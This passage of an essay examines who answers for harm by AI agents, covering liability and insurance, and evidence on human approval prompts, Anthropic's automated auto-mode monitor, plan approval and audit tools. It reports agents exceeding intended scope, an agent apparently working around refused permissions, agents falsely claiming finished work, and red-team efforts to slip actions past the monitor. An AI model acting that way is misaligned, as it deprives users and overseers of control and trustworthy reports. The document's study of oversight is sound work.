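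Kolt sees some advantages in AI agents over human ones. Developers can have them keep detailed records automatically, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. The three tools still work on the people and companies behind an agent, which is why Kolt turns to liability.

Kolt warns against applying one principle of agency law to AI. He quotes Matthew Oliver, who writes that the more independently an agent acts, the less likely its principal is to be liable. Applied to AI, this would reward companies for failing to control their agents. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. A developer that can access safety tests and change the design would bear more of the liability for the model's behaviour, while the retailer would bear more for the permissions it granted. Kolt also questions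 whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable.

This is a sensible way to distribute costs, but Matthias's supporters could accept it, because a company's ability to pay doesn't show that it did anything wrong.

### Making someone pay without fault

Strict liability, the duty to compensate for harm regardless of fault, is the most direct response to the gap. The EU already applies a form of it to defective products, and lawmakers could extend it to anyone who runs an autonomous agent. The 300 customers would then have to prove that the retailer's agent caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. The retailer couldn't reduce its liability by supervising the agent less.

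Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that we can know who pays for an accident without knowing who is responsible for it or how to prevent the next one. A rich company can treat compensation as a running cost, and risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm goes unpunished. They call it "legal solutionism" to expect a new liability rule to solve all these problems. A supporter of strict liability can reply that the rule doesn't have to solve them all, because victims need compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame, and a company that pays for every accident has a reason to look for cheap ways to prevent them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't oppose better liability rules, as long as other forms of responsibility accompany them.

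Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to pay for any harm. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Lawmakers could require every deployer to buy insurance before running an agent, much as drivers have to.

Insurance is difficult because agents' failures may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance per year of losing £100,000. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or £1 million. If the retailers all use the same model and one faulty update would affect them all, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £100 million in one year out of a hundred. Insurers might refuse to cover this risk or charge more than small companies can afford.

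Insurers can partly address this by capping payouts, sharing the risk with other insurers and limiting how many customers with the same model they take on. They can also charge less if an agent needs release approval before it deletes anything, which would give the retailer a financial reason to add the checkpoint. But insurers need data on past failures to set these prices, and there may be very little for new agents.

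Nyholm and Lang think opaque AI does create responsibility gaps in healthcare, and they propose a more personal response. The people and organisations involved would voluntarily take on some moral responsibility, even for harm that isn't strictly their fault. A hospital director might apologise to a patient, explain what happened and promise to change the procedure. Patients may value this more than a payment from an insurer. But nobody has to volunteer, and a junior doctor pressed to do so could end up in Elish's crumple zone. The proposal seems safest if the most senior people volunteer first.

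### Not building fully autonomous agents

Developers could also avoid the hardest cases by not building the systems that produce them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, mainly on grounds of safety. They describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools and decides how to use them; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance, and the system is in control instead of a person.

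Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the benefits and risks that companies, researchers and journalists attribute to agents, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Inaccuracy, for example, may lead a model with little autonomy to choose the wrong tool, but errors compound over a longer chain of steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, an agent has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about safety, including loss of life, and about people trusting unsafe systems too much. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

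Matthias had already rejected this solution. He thought tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration were too complex for simpler machines, and that most people wouldn't accept leaving them undone. Developers also compete, so a company that holds back may just lose customers to one that doesn't.

Mitchell and colleagues can reply that they oppose only full autonomy. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. For example, a programming agent that writes and runs its own code inside a sandbox still works within limits a person has set. On this reading, they want developers to keep firm limits on their agents, and their proposal would rule out few of the products that companies now use.

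That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means the proposal would close only part of the responsibility gap. An agent that can only search a database and call a ready-made delete function is below the top level on this scale, but it could still delete the records of 300 paying customers after a careful reviewer had approved the command.

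## Whether people or automated checks stop more harmful actions

The reviewer who approved the retailer's deletion had carefully read a sample of the records but had no way to see the mistake. Real reviewers often read less. When people have to approve many requests, most of them harmless, they gradually stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Some developers have concluded that people catch so few harmful actions this way that another model should check instead. It is also hard to hold someone accountable for an approval that almost anyone in their position would have given.

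### The case for replacing the prompt

Approval prompts slow the work down. One of the programmers Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. If the person approves nearly everything anyway, the company gets little protection in exchange for the delay.

People may also respond to prompts by disabling them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of the tool's users had at some point turned the prompts off or picked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. For these users, an automated check would often add review where there was none.

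Some prompts fail even when the person reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and lists the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so more attention wouldn't have helped much.

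A model can examine every action in a session of several hours without getting tired or bored. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, but those who chose to use it may already have been more productive.

### What Anthropic's check does

The check is part of a setting called auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that only read or search skip the check, as do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review and undo those edits later. A second language model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, before they take effect.

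This model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk the check into a bad decision. It judges whether the action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. Dangerous actions include destroying data permanently, sending data outside the company, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. The check interprets authorisation narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

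The check works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again with more reasoning and can let it go ahead. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, while both stages together blocked four. But on a small set of real dangerous actions, adding the second stage raised the share that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter check, but users would have faced frequent false alarms and might well have turned it off.

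When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person for approval. If the agent has no way to ask, it stops. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

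Auto mode might well stop the retailer's agent, since deleting thousands of live records is destructive and permanent. But it wouldn't identify the error, because neither the request nor the command mentions repair contracts. This kind of check is better suited to catching overreach than mistakes in carrying out what the user asked for.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the automated check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

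The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
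| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both human approval and the automated check, and either could stop a command, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than with the check alone (89.0%). Someone would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to stop those six.

The testers did particularly badly on the commands that the check missed. They refused 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have been harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a handful of unusual ones could also explain the pattern.

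It matters a great deal whether the check or a person makes the final decision. If the check had only flagged commands for the testers to block or allow, and the testers had made the same decisions, only the 137 commands that both they and the check rejected would have been stopped, or 13.0%. That is slightly worse than having the testers review everything without the check. People might look more carefully at a command that a model has already flagged, but a company shouldn't assume so without testing it.

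The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but those who clicked through prompts without reading them would also have reached 50 prompts sooner, so part of the decline may reflect who was still answering prompts at that stage. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts.

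These results raise a problem for the view that people should answer for an action if they had the information, authority and time to stop it. The testers nominally had all three. The command was on the screen, and they could refuse it. A supporter of that view could say that the 910 who approved it were careless and should answer for it, which may be true of many of them. But when 86% of people in the same position fail, a company that puts another person there can expect that person to fail too, so it would be reasonable to ask the company why it relied on the prompt.

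### Why a high approval rate proves little

The figure developers quote most often is the approval rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it reported 93% in an earlier post on auto mode. It thinks the 97% suggests that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate reveals little about whether people are careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, far more than the perfect reviewer would, perhaps because they don't like how the agent is going about the task. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but a plan also contains much more to disagree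 with than a single request. Judging whether people are careless requires knowing how they respond to dangerous requests, which the experiment with testers measured.

People also say that they read selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people do act as they report, they could approve nearly every request and still stop a rare harmful one.

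Another survey is less reassuring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 programmers surveyed in August and September 2026 often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The share approving at least one kind this way was 61% among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

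Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make programmers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Programmers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other programmers did.

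Because the survey didn't use a random sample, Wu and colleagues treat these links as exploratory. Approving familiar actions without a close look may also be sensible, especially inside a sandbox. However, programmers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. The researchers suggest that seeing these changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

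Although 76.6% of respondents said they take extra care over risky requests, only 13.6% of participants in Anthropic's experiment refused one. The groups and settings were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how closely they read requests.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety monitoring had flagged each session, and the users had agreed to let it analyse their data. One scale measured the severity of any harm. A reversible change in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

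Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Real work is better evidence than a staged task in some ways, but nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. Auto mode was optional in those months, and Anthropic was already telling people that it couldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have approved actions themselves where a mistake can destroy live data. Manual approval would then look more dangerous even if it worked as well as the automated check.

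The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each type its monitoring flagged. The comparison between the two modes depends heavily on those missing numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of those in auto mode. The serious unrequested harm found in flagged sessions would then affect about 0.06% of all manually approved sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

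The comparison therefore adds little to the experiment's evidence that the check is better than people. It is more useful as evidence that serious harm gets past human approval outside the laboratory, because in the sessions with manual approval, somebody had presumably either approved the harmful action or set a rule that allowed it.

### An experiment with everyday tasks

People outside the software industry did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American adults supervise an imaginary assistant through one scripted day. The assistant handled email, the calendar, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. It proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting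 an old timesheet.

Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants decided on every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants set rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

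| Permission design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% (96 of 238) |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% (142 of 308) |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 60.4% (148 of 245) |

The difference between the first two designs is small enough to be chance. In the second, the model flagged actions and left the decision to a person. It flagged every overreaching action, but participants approved nearly half of them. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably better at refusing these actions. If the model had been able to block them, none would have gone ahead, though some participants might have been annoyed to lose ones they wanted.

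Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of those (67%). "Never" rules blocked another 31, and "allow" rules let 15 through. After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. It also blocked about 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

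Private information is the clearest case. None of the required actions involved it, so a "never" rule would have blocked all overreach involving private information without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Participants couldn't know what the assistant would try to do, so not ruling out access in advance may have seemed reasonable.

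It isn't clear why this group approved so much more often when prompts appeared. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Yan also added participants to this group after the first round of random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants reported a lot of control in all three designs, so a company can't judge how well its approval system works by how much control users feel they have. The rules didn't reliably save time. People who set rules spent an average of 129 seconds on setup and decisions, compared with 142 seconds for those asked to approve every action.

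### Why the two groups of people differed so much

People who reviewed each action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is surprising because the commands were clearly dangerous and much of the overreach was mild. Some approvals in Yan's experiment may not even have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who saw every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share of overreach they let through falls from 40% to 32%.

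Differences in attention probably explain more. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Just before supervising it, they had answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. The testers were in the middle of a coding study, so the prompts interrupted work they were trying to finish.

The number of prompts also differed, with Yan's participants seeing at most 18 and some testers more than 50. But this can't account for most of the gap, because even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

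The rarity of harmful actions may matter more than the total number of actions. In Yan's scripted day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. A tester saw one dangerous command among what might be dozens of harmless ones, and each harmless prompt gave them more reason to expect another. Real work is much closer to the testers' situation, because people would soon stop using an agent that overreached on more than a third of its actions.

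The prompts in Yan's experiment were also easier to understand because they described each action in ordinary language, including details such as the amount of money or the recipient. The testers, by contrast, had to recognise the danger in the text of a command, which can be difficult even for a programmer.

The experiments differ in all these ways, so they don't show how much each factor matters. But a deployer can change most of the factors by cutting the number of prompts, describing the consequences in plain language and giving the reviewer no competing task. If reviewers then caught 60% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, they would stop about 70 of the 116 instead of six. Detection would rise from 89% to about 96%, which might be worthwhile where a single mistake could be very expensive. The 60% is optimistic, though, because the testers found those commands especially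 hard to spot.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the check doing well, since it was testing its own product and published the results in the article announcing the product's new default setting. However, an outside company recorded the testers' answers, and with 1,053 people the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The more serious doubts are about the test's setting and the choice of commands.

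The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they could reasonably assume that nothing important would break, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. Someone protecting their own company's live database might read more closely before approving an action. The survey of 203 programmers gives some reason to doubt this, since those in safety-critical work reported approving actions less carefully, but survey answers don't establish how people would behave.

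The check's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that it doesn't block indiscriminately. But those tests used an earlier version of the check and actions from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may not be typical.

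The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, while real overreach is often less obvious. Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode reports a test of the check on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The check missed 17%, or about nine, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

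Those 52 actions include only ones that an employee refused at the time or somebody flagged afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Because people stopped some of the 52, the set also can't support a claim that people catch hardly anything. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for users who carefully approve every action by hand.

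Two outside firms have tested the check at Anthropic's request, but neither compared it with people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past it in a two-week pilot. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the other test, Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when those models ran without the check, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the check.

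There is little independent evidence. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) is a programmer's blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name. Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. In the meantime, he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad command.

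Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment with testers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested an early version of the check. According to Yan, they used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some actions that went too far. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured harm in 14.8% of risky programming tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, but they used another company's model as the checker and a different setup. Both studies suggest that the check would do worse on harder cases than it did in Anthropic's experiment, but neither shows how people would have done on the same cases.

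For routine work with many prompts, the evidence favours the automated check. People would have to be several times better than the testers to match it, and the surveys give little sign that they are. The comparison is much less certain for a small number of important decisions. Anthropic found that people missed 86% of dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who reviews three such changes a week, unlike a tester on their fiftieth prompt, knows that each decision matters and has time to find out what the change would do. Whether programmers in that position catch most of the harmful changes is still largely untested.

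## Whether approving a plan or a release covers the steps taken

Someone who reviews three important changes a week will often see only the plan before the agent starts or the finished work before it goes live. Neither shows most of what the agent does in between. If the agent causes harm during those steps, the plan or release will still have an employee's name on it, and the company is likely to question that employee first.

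### The task, the operations and the outcome

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay from a series produced with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, distinguishes three levels of an agent's work. The user authorises a task in ordinary language, such as "build a customer database". The agent performs operations, such as opening a file or running a command, and most permission settings apply at this level. The outcome is the combined result of the operations. Huang argues that approval at one level doesn't establish approval at the others. A log might show that a user gave 47 approvals without showing what they led to.

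Suppose the retailer asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The retailer keeps daily backups for a year, plus a separate archive of monthly copies. On Monday, the agent proposes keeping the daily backups for only 30 days, and a reviewer agrees because the archive holds older copies. On Thursday, it proposes deleting the archive, and a different reviewer agrees because she believes the daily backups go back a year. Either change would have been acceptable on its own, and both serve the task. Together they leave the retailer with no backup more than 30 days old, which nobody approved. If the accounts team discovers in March that someone damaged the October invoices months earlier, it can't restore them.

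Steps that are acceptable individually can also add up to too much. An agent that may refund up to £50 without asking can pay out £20,000 over a weekend by issuing 400 refunds. A daily limit on the total would stop this. The backups are harder to protect because no total gets too large. The second reviewer would have needed to know what the first had approved.

Huang's own main examples, incidents involving agents from Replit and Amazon, fit the argument less well. In both, the harm came from a single operation, the deletion of something important, so a well-placed approval prompt might have prevented it. The essay analyzes what approvals mean more convincingly than it explains those two failures. Huang also points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight without specifying the level at which people should exercise it.

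### Why users reject more plans than single requests

People might be better at judging a plan than a single command, because a plan is closer to the outcome. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but the two percentages don't establish it. Suppose users object to each step of a plan as often as they object to a single request, 3% of the time, and that their objections are independent. They would then reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without looking at any step more carefully. Users may also reject a plan just to add a detail, since the agent hasn't yet done any work that would be lost.

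Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or plans behind these figures, or report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. The figures do show that people reject some of the plans agents propose. Testing whether they reject the right ones would require showing them plans with known faults.

### An experiment with good and flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran an experiment with 248 people from an online research platform. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent's plan was correct for three tasks (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) and flawed for the other three (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair). One group could edit the plans. Another could approve or change each action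 while the agent worked. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

Participants mostly trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the group and the task. Letting people edit plans didn't reliably make their trust match the plan's quality. One participant, who found planning hard, mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

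Editing improved one flawed plan, for exchanging currency, but made all three correct plans worse on average. For example, the agent set the alarms correctly for 95% of participants when it worked alone, but for only 75% of those who could edit the plan and then had to let it run.

The currency task shows that a plan can read well and still fail. The user wanted two transactions, and the agent's plan put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the agent dropped one of the transactions. None of the participants who had to accept the original plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. Participants could spot the problem only if they knew how the software turned steps into actions. The tutorial had explained this, but many apparently overlooked it.

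The agent got 235 of the 717 cases (33%) wrong where it had a high-quality plan. In nearly all of these errors, it either filled in a detail of an action incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

Most of the 235 failures probably came from the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. Working alone, it got the right result for only 6% of participants. This rose to 23% when participants could check each action but not edit the plan, so approving actions helped, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through. On the alarm and flight tasks, the agent succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases as long as nobody had made the plan worse. A good plan was therefore strong evidence of a good result on those two tasks but almost no evidence of one on the Japan trip, and participants had no obvious way to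 tell from the plans which tasks would go wrong.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so current agents should make far fewer of these mistakes. Participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The findings about people may be less outdated than those about the agent, because the researchers suspect that the plans misled people by being plausible, and newer models write plans that are at least as plausible.

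### Approval partway through

If some errors don't show in the plan and reviewing the finished work is too late to prevent them, a company can add checks in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put them. In a preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked reviewing an agent's work only at the end. When participants found a mistake, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it.

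The researchers turned this pattern into a calculation. For each possible stopping point, it adds the time the user needs to check the work so far to the expected time lost in finding an error and redoing the later steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule that takes the least time overall. An agent should stop more often if it makes frequent mistakes, and can run for longer if they are quick to correct.

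Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried both the calculated checks and a single check at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong. Checks along the way saved about 29% of the time if the error came early and about 2% if it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower if it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average than one at the end, because participants only had to think about the most recent steps. Reviewing fewer steps at a time also helps accountability, since someone who approves four steps can reasonably answer for more of them than someone who approves 16 at once.

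The study measured time, though, not how many mistakes people missed. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so they had good reason to look for one. Every mistake could also be reversed after a short wait. The retailer's agent can't undo a deletion if there is no backup, and the schedule that takes the least time might put the check just after the deletion. For operations like this, the company has to require approval beforehand, even if that slows the work.

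### How agents depart from what someone approved

After someone approves a plan, the agent can depart from it without doing anything the software forbids. It may get a detail wrong, as with the trip to Japan, or settle a question the plan left open. It may also have wider permissions than the plan needs.

Salerno and colleagues collected examples of the last problem in their 18 interviews with software practitioners. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document without being asked. Both agents stayed within their permissions, which were broader than their users wanted and were the only limits the software enforced.

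People seem to have the task in mind when they grant access. In the follow-up survey, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% said they were more likely to grant one with clearly limited scope. But a permission usually outlasts the request that prompted it. Someone who lets an agent edit files in a folder to fix an invoice template has also let it edit the price list stored there.

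An agent can also change its approach when something blocks it. One interviewee was using OpenAI's Codex to find a fault, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues are more cautious, because Codex may have found an acceptable alternative and the interviewee couldn't tell which had happened.

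A refusal can be ambiguous. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may object only to opening that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password. An agent that gets the password from somewhere else respects the refusal only in the first sense. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users say which they mean. The same ambiguity arises when a reviewer crosses out a step in a plan, because the agent may still look for another way to achieve what the step was for.

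These accounts come from people's memories of their own work, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong experiences or opinions. The accounts show that agents sometimes go beyond what users intended while staying within their permissions, but not how often this happens.

### Checking the agent's record against the request

Asking an agent whether it kept to its plan is the easiest way to check, but its answer may be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 programmers, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Reading the full record of what the agent did is more reliable, but few people have the time.

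Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose having another model find the decisions a user ought to check and point to the evidence for each. Before that model sees the record, ordinary software breaks it into small pieces, such as a command and its result, and notes where each piece came from. The software then groups what the user asked for with what the agent did and what it reported back. It follows fixed rules, so no model can invent or rewrite the evidence. The model then compares the organised record with the user's requirements.

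They tested eight models on three kinds of problem in software projects:

- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted several conditions from a project's written requirements, and the model had to find the behaviour in the code that the remaining text no longer covered.
- **Hidden changes.** They altered five behaviours in each project so that the code no longer matched the requirements but still passed all its existing tests.
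- **Real objections.** They cut records of real programming sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had decided, and the model had to identify that decision.

The hidden changes matter most for release approval. Suppose a quiz program's requirements say that an answer must match exactly, but the agent writes code that also accepts similar answers. If no test covers the difference, all the tests pass. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that many programmers treat passing tests as evidence of correct code, and those programmers would probably approve this release.

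The models missed a lot. No model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure for the hidden changes. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 at identifying the decisions that real users objected to when they read the ordinary record. Organising the evidence raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52.

Real work may be harder still, because the sessions include only decisions that users noticed and complained about. Such a report can give a reviewer something specific to question before signing, but an empty report doesn't show that the agent kept to the plan.

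### What the released code leaves out

A software release usually gets a more formal review than a plan, but the reviewer looks at the finished code. Suppose an agent has to fix a rounding error in the retailer's invoices. To reproduce the error, it copies 2,000 customer records to an outside testing service. It then changes four lines of code, which fixes the error. The reviewer can read all four lines, run the tests and correctly approve the change, but nothing in the code shows that the records left the company.

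Programmers who review code closely don't necessarily look as closely at what the agent does while writing it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Many probably review the code closely because they expect to maintain it, while a command is finished as soon as it has run.

A company could check the actions afterwards only if someone kept a record. Of the 203 programmers, 41 (20%) said they logged or audited what their agents did, while 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. If both figures are accurate, many programmers rely on noticing a problem when the prompt appears, and would have trouble finding out later what they had approved. Some agents keep their own logs, but those are of little use if nobody reads them.

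These answers are self-reported, so programmers may have overstated how carefully they review code, and they may have interpreted "close review" differently. The survey also didn't ask which actions they had allowed in advance. Still, a company can't assume that someone who reviewed the code carefully was also careful about the commands.

Even the code may get less scrutiny than an approval implies. Half of the programmers admitted to sometimes approving agent-written code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would have taken too long. 46% feared having to answer for code that they found unclear or that no longer felt like their own.

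### Reviewers with twice as much to approve

Agents also produce more work for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

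The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped partly by having software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
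| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and only about a fifth had a reviewer's written comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment, but if reviewers had examined the additional work as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on.

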